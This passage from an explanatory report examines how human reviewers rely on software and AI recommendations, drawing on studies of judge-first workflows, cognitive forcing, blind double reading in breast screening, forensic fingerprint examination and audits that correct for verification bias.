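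The employer also has to plant errors at the rate it announces. A reviewer who puts in an effort of 0.5 and believes that 2% of cases contain planted errors expects a bonus about once in 100 cases. If she goes 400 cases without one, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, she has good reason to think the employer has stopped planting errors and good reason to stop looking for them.

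## Judging the case before seeing the recommendation: experiments with decision aids

Besides planting errors to test whether a reviewer checks what the software proposes, an employer can require her to judge each case before the software shows her anything. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls this a two-step workflow, and researchers who study advice call it a judge-advisor system. Her answer in the first step is her blind first judgment.

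Suppose an insurance assessor has to estimate the cost of repairing a damaged car.

1. The software shows her the photographs and the garage's report, but not its own estimate.
2. She enters £4,000 and says how confident she is. The software stores and locks both answers.
3. The software reveals its recommendation of £5,000.
4. She makes the final decision. She can keep her figure, adopt the software's or choose another, and she settles on £4,400.
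5. The software logs the change and her new level of confidence.

The procedure fails if something else on the screen reveals the recommendation. For example, a hiring manager who sees candidates listed in order of their scores can infer the recommendation before opening a file.

When the reviewer judges a case before seeing the recommendation, the log records her own judgment and whether the software disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements by who was right and whether the person gave way, which gives four outcomes when there are two possible answers.

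| | Reviewer keeps her first answer | Reviewer switches to the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right, recommendation wrong** | Correct override | Missed error caused by the recommendation |
| **First answer wrong, recommendation right** | Wrongful override | Her error corrected |

When a person's first answer matches the recommendation, nobody can tell whether she relied on the software or on her own judgment. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with AI advice, reports the *switch fraction*, the share of cases where a person changed her answer to match the AI's. A high switch fraction can mean that people are correcting their mistakes or abandoning right answers, so an employer needs to know the correct answers to interpret it.

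Suppose the software errs on 2% of 10,000 cases, and a reviewer working alone errs on 10%, independently of the software. They will disagree on 1,160 cases, which include 180 of the software's 200 errors. Both are wrong on the other 20, so those cases are logged as agreements. If the same cases are hard for both, which is likely, fewer of the software's errors will show up as disagreements.

Some designs show the recommendation only when it differs from the participant's first answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used this design after a trial in which none of ten students changed an answer that the advice confirmed. This saves time, but ten students is a small sample, and people soon learn that no advice means the software agrees.

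### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers measure how far a person moved towards the advice with the *weight of advice*, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) defines as

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

The assessor's weight is (4,400 − 4,000) / (5,000 − 4,000) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the software, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its figure. We can't tell from the weight whether she was right to move. If the repair costs £4,000, she moved £400 too far, and if it costs £5,000, she should have moved another £600.

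Weight of advice can take absurd values when the advice is close to the person's first estimate. If an assessor first estimated £4,000, the software recommended £4,020 and she settled on £4,100, her weight of advice would be 5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with 69 people, therefore leaves out cases where the advice and the first estimate were less than five units apart, and limits the remaining values to between 0 and 1. The average weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A statistical model fitted to the same rounds gave 0.55 for both, so the method of calculation affected the result more than the source of the advice did.

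An average can also hide how individuals use advice. If two in five reviewers copy the software's answer and the rest ignore it, the average weight is 0.4, although nobody combined the advice with their own judgment. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* avoids this by measuring separately how often people changed their answer and how far they moved when they did.

### Two anchors

If the assessor had seen the £5,000 first, she might have started from it, adjusted downwards and stopped at £4,700, the first figure that seemed plausible. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) traces it to the work of Tversky and Kahneman in 1974. The paper attributes anchoring to a shortage of time or attention, which makes people stop adjusting too early, so one remedy is to give them more time.

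Judging first gives the assessor a starting point of her own, but this can become an anchor too, and she may stick to £4,000 when there is good reason to accept the software's figure of £5,000. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which reviews both orders of work, reports that people who judge first follow wrong recommendations less often, but experts who do so also use less of the advice when the AI is more accurate than they are.

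Disagreeing with the software can damage people's trust in it. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people made their own decision at each step of a complex task. This could reduce overreliance when the AI's advice was misleading, but people who made a mistake at an earlier step sometimes rejected good advice later. The paper suggests that, without feedback, they took the AI's disagreement with them as a sign that it was inaccurate.

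### Predicting before seeing an algorithm's score

In one of the largest early tests, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people online to predict the outcomes of real past cases. In one setting, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. In the other, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. The algorithms were simple by current standards, using five facts about each defendant or seven about each loan.

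Each participant judged 40 cases. A prediction earned a score of 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who predicted a 30% chance of default for a borrower who repaid scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Participants received a flat $2, plus 5 cents times the score for each prediction.

Of the six groups, one worked without the algorithm, one saw its prediction along with the case, and one made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then predicted again.

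| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's prediction shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Predicting first: before seeing the algorithm's prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Predicting first: after seeing it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's had the best final scores of any group. Their advantage over participants who were shown the algorithm's prediction from the start was statistically significant in both settings but tiny, worth about 1.6 cents over 40 defendants and 2.2 cents over 40 loans at the experiment's rate of pay. Participants would still have done better on average by copying the algorithm.

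People's first predictions, made before they saw the algorithm's prediction for that case, were still far better than those of the group that never saw the algorithm. Green and Chen conclude that seeing its predictions on earlier cases had trained participants. Such training improves the reviewer's skill but makes her first judgment less independent. If the software has a blind spot, she may learn it too, and it will no longer show up in the log of disagreements.

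Predicting first did not help people tell the algorithm's good predictions from its bad ones. Participants who predicted first relied on the algorithm no more when its predictions were accurate than when they were poor. On loans, those who were more confident in their decisions did slightly worse.

Making a prediction before seeing the algorithm's may have reduced racial bias. People who saw the algorithm's prediction immediately tended to set a higher risk than it did for black defendants and a lower risk for white ones, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. In the group that predicted first, the gap was 0.6 points. Green and Chen also found that the algorithm's influence was more equal across races in this group, but that comparison is weaker. They measured influence in this group from each person's own first prediction, which could already contain some bias, and in the other groups from the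 average prediction of people without the algorithm.

### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. One had people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion. The 199 online participants in the analysis saw pictures of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the scored meals it missed the right ingredient and proposed replacing another.

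In the first of three forcing designs, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with the AI's level of confidence, or worked without AI. The figures below are for picking the right ingredient to remove.

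| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI where it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, more than tripling the catch rate, though people without any AI still did much better on the same meals. But it did not significantly change total accuracy. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw its suggestion at once, and in about 67% with forcing. So they probably rejected some good suggestions too, and because good suggestions were three times as common as bad ones, this cancelled most of the gain.

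The experiment supports making people think before they accept a suggestion. However, the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded first judgment over a 30-second delay.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by how much they enjoy demanding thought, which psychologists call *need for cognition*. On the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only the half who enjoyed thinking more. The same half liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, so an employer who introduces the procedure may annoy the people who benefit from it most.

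### Experiments since 2024

Later results are mixed, partly because the experiments measure different things. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People without help got 33.0% right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8%. Those who answered first and could then consult it got 66.7%, up from 38.5% on their first attempt. They also used more of the prepared questions for ChatGPT, an average of 1.33 compared with 0.63 for those who had it from the start.

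ChatGPT's replies were always correct, so the experiment could not detect overreliance. It shows that people may make better use of good advice after trying the problem themselves, rather than cling to their first answer. One possible reason is that people can recognise the right answer to these puzzles once they see it explained, which is seldom true of a repair estimate. The groups also ended up unequal, with 50 people in the group without help, 41 in the second and 39 in the third. Hussein Keke and colleagues had removed 17 people for inconsistent answers, such as claiming to have used ChatGPT without opening any of its replies. If most of them came from the two groups with ChatGPT, the people left in those groups may have been more attentive.

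*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations on a harder professional judgment, the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, which fits the pattern in the meal experiment.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested decision aids on 122 questions about which an AI model was unsure. Showing people the model's two likeliest answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but had no significant effect on those it got wrong. This imbalance disappeared when people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. This supports hiding the recommendation, but the model got 76 of the questions wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems employers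 would normally buy.

### Time

Judging first takes longer because the reviewer has to work out an answer and then compare it with the software's. *From Evidence to Decision* reports that people who see the recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident. Buçinca and colleagues measured accuracy and people's opinions of the designs, but not the time each case took.

Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to check a recommendation, and four minutes to judge a case herself first and then compare. Over 10,000 cases, judging first adds 500 hours. If the software errs on 2% of cases and the catch rate rises by 19 percentage points, as it did with the meals, she catches 38 more errors, or one for about every 13 extra hours of work. If the software errs on only 0.1% of cases, each additional error caught takes about 260 hours. That much time might be reasonable if an error could kill someone,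 but not if it makes a refund a few pounds too high.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This depends on predicting which cases those are. If the software is confident when it is wrong, its worst errors would be handled without forcing.

### Scoring the first judgment

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) says that forcing reviewers to judge a case first changes how much effort they save by relying on the recommendation. A reviewer who has already thought about the case saves no effort by accepting the recommendation blindly. But she can skip the thinking by entering a token answer in two seconds to make the recommendation appear.

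If the employer pays only for the final decision, a reviewer can type "approve" for every application and then adopt whatever the software proposes without losing pay, so having to answer first gives her no new reason to read the file. Almost everyone in the puzzle experiment gave a first answer even though it was optional, but they had only two puzzles to solve, not 40 files a day.

Token answers, which reviewers enter without considering the case, are recognizable in the log because they arrive quickly, hardly vary, and are no more accurate on cases with known answers than the same answer given every time. A minimum reading time removes only the first sign, since a reviewer can leave the file open and look at her phone.

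If the employer pays a worker for correct first judgments, the software's reliability no longer affects her effort, because she makes those judgments before seeing the recommendation. In the worked example from the discussion of accuracy pay, effort e costs her e²/2. Suppose the usual answer is right in a share g of cases, and effort raises her chance of being right from g to g + (1 − g)e. If each correct first judgment pays R, she chooses e = R(1 − g).

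| Share of cases where the usual answer is right (g) | Pay per correct first judgment (R) for effort 0.5 | Expected pay per case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 5 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 50 | 49.75 |

With evenly mixed cases, this is far cheaper than paying for correct final decisions when the software is reliable. But the last two rows match the figures for accuracy pay with software that errs on 10% and 1% of cases. A reviewer who knows that 99% of applications deserve approval can be right as often by approving every one as by copying software that is 99% accurate. The employer can prevent this by scoring equal numbers of applications that deserve approval and rejection, so that typing "approve" every time is right only half the time. It will probably need cases with known answers to find enough of the rarer kind.

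If an employer scored first judgments by whether they matched the software's recommendation, reviewers would earn more by predicting the recommendation than by judging the case, and would lose money whenever they were right and the software was wrong. An employer may still choose this method because it needs no experts.

Paying a reviewer only for her first judgment gives her no financial reason to consider the recommendation afterwards, so her pay should also depend on her final decision. The employer should base her pay on the sum of the two scores and not on the improvement between them, because a bonus for improvement would reward her for entering a wrong answer first and then correcting it.

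### Software far more accurate than the reviewer

Judging first helps only if the reviewer can tell, after a disagreement, whether she or the software was right. This gets harder as the software improves, because a larger share of the disagreements come from her own mistakes. The table again assumes that she errs on 10% of cases when she works alone, and that her errors are independent of the software's.

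| Software's error rate | Disagreements in 10,000 cases | Disagreements where the software is wrong | Share she must settle correctly to match the software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 900 | 50% |
| 2% | 1,160 | 180 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1,008 | 9 | 99% |

If the software's error rate were 0.1%, she would find nine of its ten errors by judging first, but they would be mixed with 999 errors of her own. If she kept her first answer in even 2% of the cases where she was wrong, she would overturn about 20 correct decisions, twice as many as the software got wrong. In most work, nobody can settle disagreements that reliably by looking again at the same file. New evidence, such as a phone call to the garage, might make that possible.

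In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right. If those rates held for other systems, forcing would raise total accuracy only when the software erred on more than about a fifth of cases. At a 2% error rate, it would catch 38 more errors in 10,000 cases and lose about 490 right answers. People would probably reject fewer suggestions from a system they knew to be that good, so the real loss should be smaller. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports a similar result from a clinical imaging experiment. The AI outperformed everyone, and people who saw its findings immediately did slightly better than those who judged first, though the experiment was too small to confirm the difference.

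For numerical estimates, the weight of advice determines how much more accurate the software can be before the reviewer's input makes the final estimate worse than the software's alone. Suppose her errors and the software's are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low. If she gives the advice a weight w, her final estimate is more accurate on average than the software's only if her own typical error is less than √((1 + w)/(1 − w)) times the software's. With a weight of 0.41, the limit is about 1.5 times. If her typical error is three times the software's, the best weight is 0.9, and even then her final estimate is only about 5% more accurate than the software's alone.

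In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested an algorithm that gives advice only when it is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with advice on every case. However, the system suits work where people are usually right and the software fills gaps. When the software is far more accurate than the reviewer, advice would help in nearly all the cases she finds difficult, so the system would advise her on nearly all of them.

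An employer with very accurate software could still ask reviewers to judge a random sample of cases before seeing the recommendation, mainly to monitor the software. In the example, reviewers and the software disagree on 11.6% of cases when the software errs on 2%. In a sample of 1,000 cases, chance moves that rate by about one percentage point. A rise to 15% would therefore be unlikely to be due to chance, and would suggest that the software's error rate had tripled to about 6%, unless the reviewers had become less careful. Cases with known answers would show whether the software or the reviewers had changed.

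## Blind first readings in medicine and forensic science

Radiologists and fingerprint examiners also work with recommendations, and researchers have studied what changes when they judge a case before seeing one. Some of the evidence comes from real patients and from casework that examiners believed was real. In several settings the recommendation came from a colleague rather than software, so the effects are not limited to software.

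### Software as second or concurrent reader

Radiologists use diagnostic software mainly as a *second reader* or a *concurrent reader*. A second reader shows its findings only after the radiologist has read the images unaided, so the radiologist's first judgment is blind. A concurrent reader shows them from the start. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes the evidence comparing the two on chest CT scans as limited and varied. Several studies found concurrent use faster and only slightly less accurate, but they often tested a single task.

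Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reviewed seven studies of radiologists looking for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. In the five studies that used software as a second reader, radiologists found between 21% and about 73% of nodules unaided and between 38% and 86% with the software. In the three that used it concurrently (one study tested both), they found 64% to 72% unaided and 80% to 84% with it. These ranges cannot show which way of using the software is better, because the radiologists' unaided detection rates differed so much.

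The second-reader arrangement added an average of 78 seconds per scan, and concurrent use saved 11 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant. The studies date from 2010 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about current systems.

A colleague's marks can help in the same way. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists in a British lung screening trial read 369 scans either independently or starting from nodules that a radiographer had marked. They found 90.8% of nodules with the marks and 77.5% without them, and took 7.2 minutes per scan instead of 9.1, not counting the radiographer's time. They also made more false detections, 0.60 per scan against 0.33. Per 100 scans, that is about 25 more nodules and 27 more false detections. The study did not test whether radiologists would do better still by reading first and checking the marks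 afterwards.

### Veterinary radiologists and the order of reading

*Who Goes First?* tested whether it matters if radiologists see software's findings before or after recording their own diagnosis. Fogliato and colleagues split 19 veterinary radiologists into two groups with similar experience, gave them X-rays of 40 dogs, and asked which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. Eleven saw the software's findings alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the software's findings and could revise. Ground truth was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image earlier.

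| | Software shown from the start | Software shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the software | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the software was right, clearer findings only | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the software was wrong, clearer findings only | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the software useful | 36% | 17% |

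The radiologists who judged first were more independent, but not measurably more accurate. The four-point gap in catch rate (fourth row) is well within the range of chance. Taken at face value, the third and fourth rows imply that judging first would raise accuracy only if the software erred on more than a third of findings, and it erred on about 6%. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%, higher than either group.

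The radiologists who judged first made little use of the software. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers and gave way in only about 5% of the cases where they and the software disagreed. When they marked a finding that the software had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, against 11% for radiologists who had seen the software's output from the start. For findings that needed urgent care, the rates were 9% and 22%. Committing to an answer early seems to have made radiologists treat disagreements as settled. The rates for second opinions are unstable, though, because some radiologists never asked for one.

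Judging first appeared to add little time, with the two groups averaging 189 and 191 seconds per image. However, individuals varied from about one minute to more than six, so a real difference could easily go undetected in a group of this size. The radiologists who judged first still felt the software slowed them down, rating its help with speed 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. All of them knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

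Doctors sometimes act on advice that arrives late. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes five junior specialists who made their own diagnoses and then reviewed an AI agent's suggestions. When a specialist's first diagnosis was wrong and the agent disagreed, the specialist corrected it 35.4% to 47.2% of the time. Some also dropped correct diagnoses for wrong suggestions. The vets' 5% covers every disagreement, including those where the vet was right, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of reviewer and the support the software gives for its answer both matter.

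### Two readers for every mammogram

Many European breast screening programmes use *double reading*, in which two people read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If the second reader can see the first reader's decision, that decision acts as a colleague's recommendation.

Double reading is expensive. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening examinations that two people read without seeing each other's decisions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, one for about every 1,200 extra readings. Hiding the first decision from the second reader is a much smaller change than adding a second reader, because a programme that uses double reading already pays for both readings.

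Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, examined the effect of hiding the first reader's opinion from the second reader, using data on 1,119,191 women from 43 centres in England. The screening software could mask the first opinion by showing only the word "Entered". Second readers worked blind for about a third of the women. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a group decided, in a step called *arbitration*.

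| | Second reader blind | Second reader not blind |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the readers disagreed | 3.57% | 3.37% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

Among women attending for the first time, second readers who could see that a colleague wanted a recall agreed 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for blind readers. When the colleague had not recalled the woman, second readers recalled about 2.3% whether or not they could see the decision. So second readers copied some of their colleagues' recalls. This does harm because a recall that both readers agree on skips arbitration, where someone might have noticed that it was a false alarm.

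Blind second reading was associated with about 200 more disagreements to settle, 200 fewer recalls and 22 more cancers found per 100,000 women. The difference in cancers was not statistically significant, so the likely gain is in sparing healthy women further tests. Even that gain is uncertain, because Cooper and colleagues did not assign centres to the two arrangements, and those with blind second reading may have had more experienced readers. First readers at those centres also recalled fewer women (5.09% against 5.35%), although a first reader has no earlier decision to copy. The pattern held in six centres that used both arrangements, which makes a difference in experience a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

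Cooper and colleagues also summarise Dutch research by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, who compared blind and open second reading in a programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Klompenhouwer's group later estimated what would have happened if a third reader had settled the disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and cancers that surface later count as missed.

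| | Recall every disagreement: blind | Recall every disagreement: not blind | Third reader decides: blind | Third reader decides: not blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity | 83.1% | 75.5% | 76% | 72.7% |

When every disagreement led to a recall, blind reading found a larger share of the cancers but also led to more recalls and more biopsies of harmless tissue. Third readers would have removed all of the extra recalls, but also more than half of the gain in sensitivity. The effect of blinding therefore depends on what happens to the disagreements it produces. In the experiments with decision aids, and among the vets, reviewers had to settle each disagreement themselves after they had already taken a side. Blind reading may look more useful in breast screening than in those experiments because a third reader has not yet taken a side.

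### Second readers who may look

The Scottish breast screening service uses partial blinding, hiding the first reader's decision but letting the second reader reveal it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 of its cases. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more years of experience than they did, and less often with those who had fewer. Four of the ten readers who could be tested also agreed with the same partners at different rates depending on who read first. If agreement depended only on the two readers' skill, the order would not matter.

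The data did not show which second readers had looked at the first reader's result, so the evidence of copying is indirect. De Vries and colleagues found no link between how often a pair of readers agreed and how many cancers they detected, but many pairs had read too few cases for a reliable estimate.

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, a pair of readers scoring 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair scoring 0.4. A manager who judged readers by how few cases they sent to arbitration would therefore reward them for looking at each other's readings.

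### Marks from a machine or a colleague

Some newer systems take the first reader's place. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the marks on the image came from a commercial AI system or from one of five radiologists, and whether to tell the second reader the source. The second readers saw the marks from the start.

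The second readers caught 20 of the 52 cancers that a first reader had missed and removed 193 of 394 false alarms, counting each breast separately. Their final decisions were right 85.0% of the time after a human first reader and 80.8% after the AI, which raised more false alarms. But their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI.

That could mean that radiologists examine a machine's marks more sceptically than a colleague's, or that the machine's mistakes were easier to spot. Second readers removed 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of its marks on benign masses. Telling them who or what had made the marks helped. They corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source, and in 13.6% when they did not.

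Sossavi and colleagues had no group of blind second readers, so their results don't show what hiding the marks would have done. Their radiologists were also far more likely to recall women than radiologists in a real programme. Adjusted to a normal rate of cancer, the recall rate was 168 per 1,000 women when the first reader was human and 208 when it was the AI, compared with about 40 in England. Readers who expect to see cancer in more than a third of cases may also treat a colleague's marks differently.

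*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, points out that arbitration can't correct a mistake that the AI and the human readers share.

### Recording the trace before seeing the suspect

A colleague's opinion can sway a forensic examiner, and so can the suspect's fingerprint. An examiner who has just seen a clear print from a suspect may start to find its features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that this form of circular reasoning played a part when the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid bombings. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order partly in response to that finding.

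The procedure that researchers recommend is *linear sequential unmasking*. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes its main steps, which for a fingerprint would run like this:

1. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene on its own and records its distinctive features, such as places where a ridge ends or forks.
2. Only then does she see the reference print and compare the two.
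3. She may revise her record of the mark, but only within limits, and she documents each change.

The limit on revisions makes this procedure stricter than the usual two-step workflow, in which a reviewer can freely replace her first answer. A later version covers all the information in a case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For instance, a forensic pathologist should examine the body before hearing anything about the death.

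A blind first reading requires extra record-keeping, and somebody has to hold back the reference print until the examiner has finished the first step. The case for this extra work rests largely on evidence that context biases examiners. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

As in mammography, a colleague's view influenced fingerprint examiners in only one direction. *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* reports that examiners were more likely to call a mark unsuitable for identification if they knew another examiner had done so, but knowing that a colleague had called it suitable had no such effect. An "unsuitable" verdict ends the work on a mark, so agreeing with it is also the quicker choice. The bias was weaker among certified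 examiners.

### The order of a fingerprint database's candidates

Police forces search large fingerprint databases with software that lists candidates in order of how closely they resemble the mark. The top candidate is, in effect, a recommendation. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), 23 qualified examiners worked through such lists as part of what they believed was their normal casework.

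In the first experiment, each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates, and had to compare every candidate with the mark. Most lists contained no match. In the others, the researchers placed the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. They varied the position of each mark's match between examiners, so they could compare how different examiners treated identical pairs of prints.

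The examiners missed 27.4% of the true matches, either ruling them out or calling them inconclusive. They missed 26.2% of those at the top of the list, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% near the bottom and 26.3% at the very bottom, differences that chance could explain. However, they spent longer on a true match when it came first. Quick comparisons were more likely to end in a miss, especially when the match was lower down. Dror and Wertheim conclude that position affected how hard examiners looked, and therefore what they missed. Since the examiners chose how long to spend, the link between speed and misses does not prove that speed caused the misses.

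False identifications were rare, at 49 in 55,200 comparisons, and clustered in the first two places on the list. Candidates there tend to look most like the mark, which could explain the cluster without any bias. Dror and Wertheim reply that some examiners chose a wrong candidate high on the list even though the true match was lower down. That happened only a few times, and 37 of the 49 errors may have been accidental clicks, since the examiners had selected more than one match in the same list.

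Later experiments with new prints gave mixed results. In the second experiment, false identifications again clustered near the top of the list. In the third, the position of the true match had no significant effect on misses or comparison time. The evidence that a high rank leads examiners to make false identifications is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that a low rank leads them to miss true matches.

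The examiners paid less attention to the software's similarity scores than to its ranking. In a simulated facial recognition search, by contrast, people judged a face more similar to the perpetrator's when told that the software had rated it more similar, although this information was random. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that 74% of participants in this task identified one of the candidates as the perpetrator, though all the candidates were presumably innocent.

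 Participants in that simulation were also swayed by random claims that one candidate had committed similar crimes before.

A laboratory could remove the influence of rank by shuffling the list, but some examiners would then need to make more comparisons. Most successful searches return the true match as the top candidate, and some jurisdictions let examiners stop once they find a match. In a successful search, these examiners would usually need one comparison with a ranked list, but an average of 5.5 with a shuffled list of 10 candidates and 10.5 with a shuffled list of 20.

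Shuffling might not reduce errors. In the second experiment, examiners missed more true matches when the researchers had shuffled the order (p = .004). But the examiners had no reason to suspect the shuffling and may have kept trusting the ranking. Examiners who knew that the order was random might spread their attention more evenly. Dror and Wertheim considered it premature to recommend hiding the ranking before testing whether the ranking helps examiners more than it misleads them.

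## Auditing cases where the reviewer agreed

Arbitration in breast screening cannot catch a tumour that both readers overlook, because nobody looks again at the cases on which they agree. Companies that use software recommendations can have the same gap. A manager checking a reviewer's work will probably start with the overrides, because there are few of them and each one contradicts a system the company has paid for. The cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software go unchecked.

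Agreement is the safe choice for a reviewer. Her manager is likely to find out if she overrides a correct recommendation, but probably nobody will if she accepts a wrong one, and if someone does, she can point out that the software proposed it. Overriding can also mean more paperwork, such as the log of reasons that the ICO expects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists two remedies: asking reviewers to document their reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements. The audit is the stronger remedy because reviewers can paste the same reason into every file.

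### Verification bias

Reviewer B in the earlier example overrode 120 of her 10,000 cases. If her employer rechecks only those, it will find the 80 errors she caught and her 40 wrongful overrides, but none of the 120 errors she missed among the 9,880 recommendations she accepted. Her catch rate will appear to be 100% instead of 40%. Reviewer A, who accepted everything and missed 200 errors, will have no recorded mistakes.

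Medical researchers call this distortion *verification bias*. It arises when doctors confirm a test's result mainly in people who test positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people scanned for cancer.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
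| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all people in the column | 67 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The usual correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, takes the cancer rate among biopsied people with each scan result and applies it to everyone with that result. Two-thirds of the 100 people with positive scans is about 67, and an eighth of the 400 with negative scans is 50, so the scan probably found about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

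The same calculation works for B. Suppose auditors recheck all 120 of her overrides and 500 of her agreements, and find 6 missed errors among the agreements. Each agreement they recheck represents about 20, so she probably missed about 119 errors. She caught 80, so her catch rate is 80/(80 + 119), or 40%. An employer who didn't scale up the 6 missed errors would calculate 80/(80 + 6), or 93%.

The correction is only valid if, within each column, the verified cases resemble the unverified ones. Doctors may order a biopsy after a normal scan because the patient has other symptoms, which would make the estimate of 50 cancers too high. Statisticians call this condition *missing at random*. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) sets out to improve a newer resampling method that also depends on it. An employer can meet the condition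 more easily than a hospital because it can choose at random which agreements to check. If supervisors instead pick files that look odd, the scaled-up figure will be wrong.

### From the sample to the feedback

An audit of B's agreements could run like this:

1. The employer draws a random sample of the cases she accepted and mixes in some that she overrode, so that an auditor who receives a file cannot assume that B and the software agreed.
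2. The auditor decides each case from scratch, without seeing the recommendation or B's decision.
3. Where the auditor's answer differs from B's, a second auditor decides the case too.
4. The employer counts the missed errors and scales the number up.
5. B sees the cases she missed, with an explanation, while she can still remember them.

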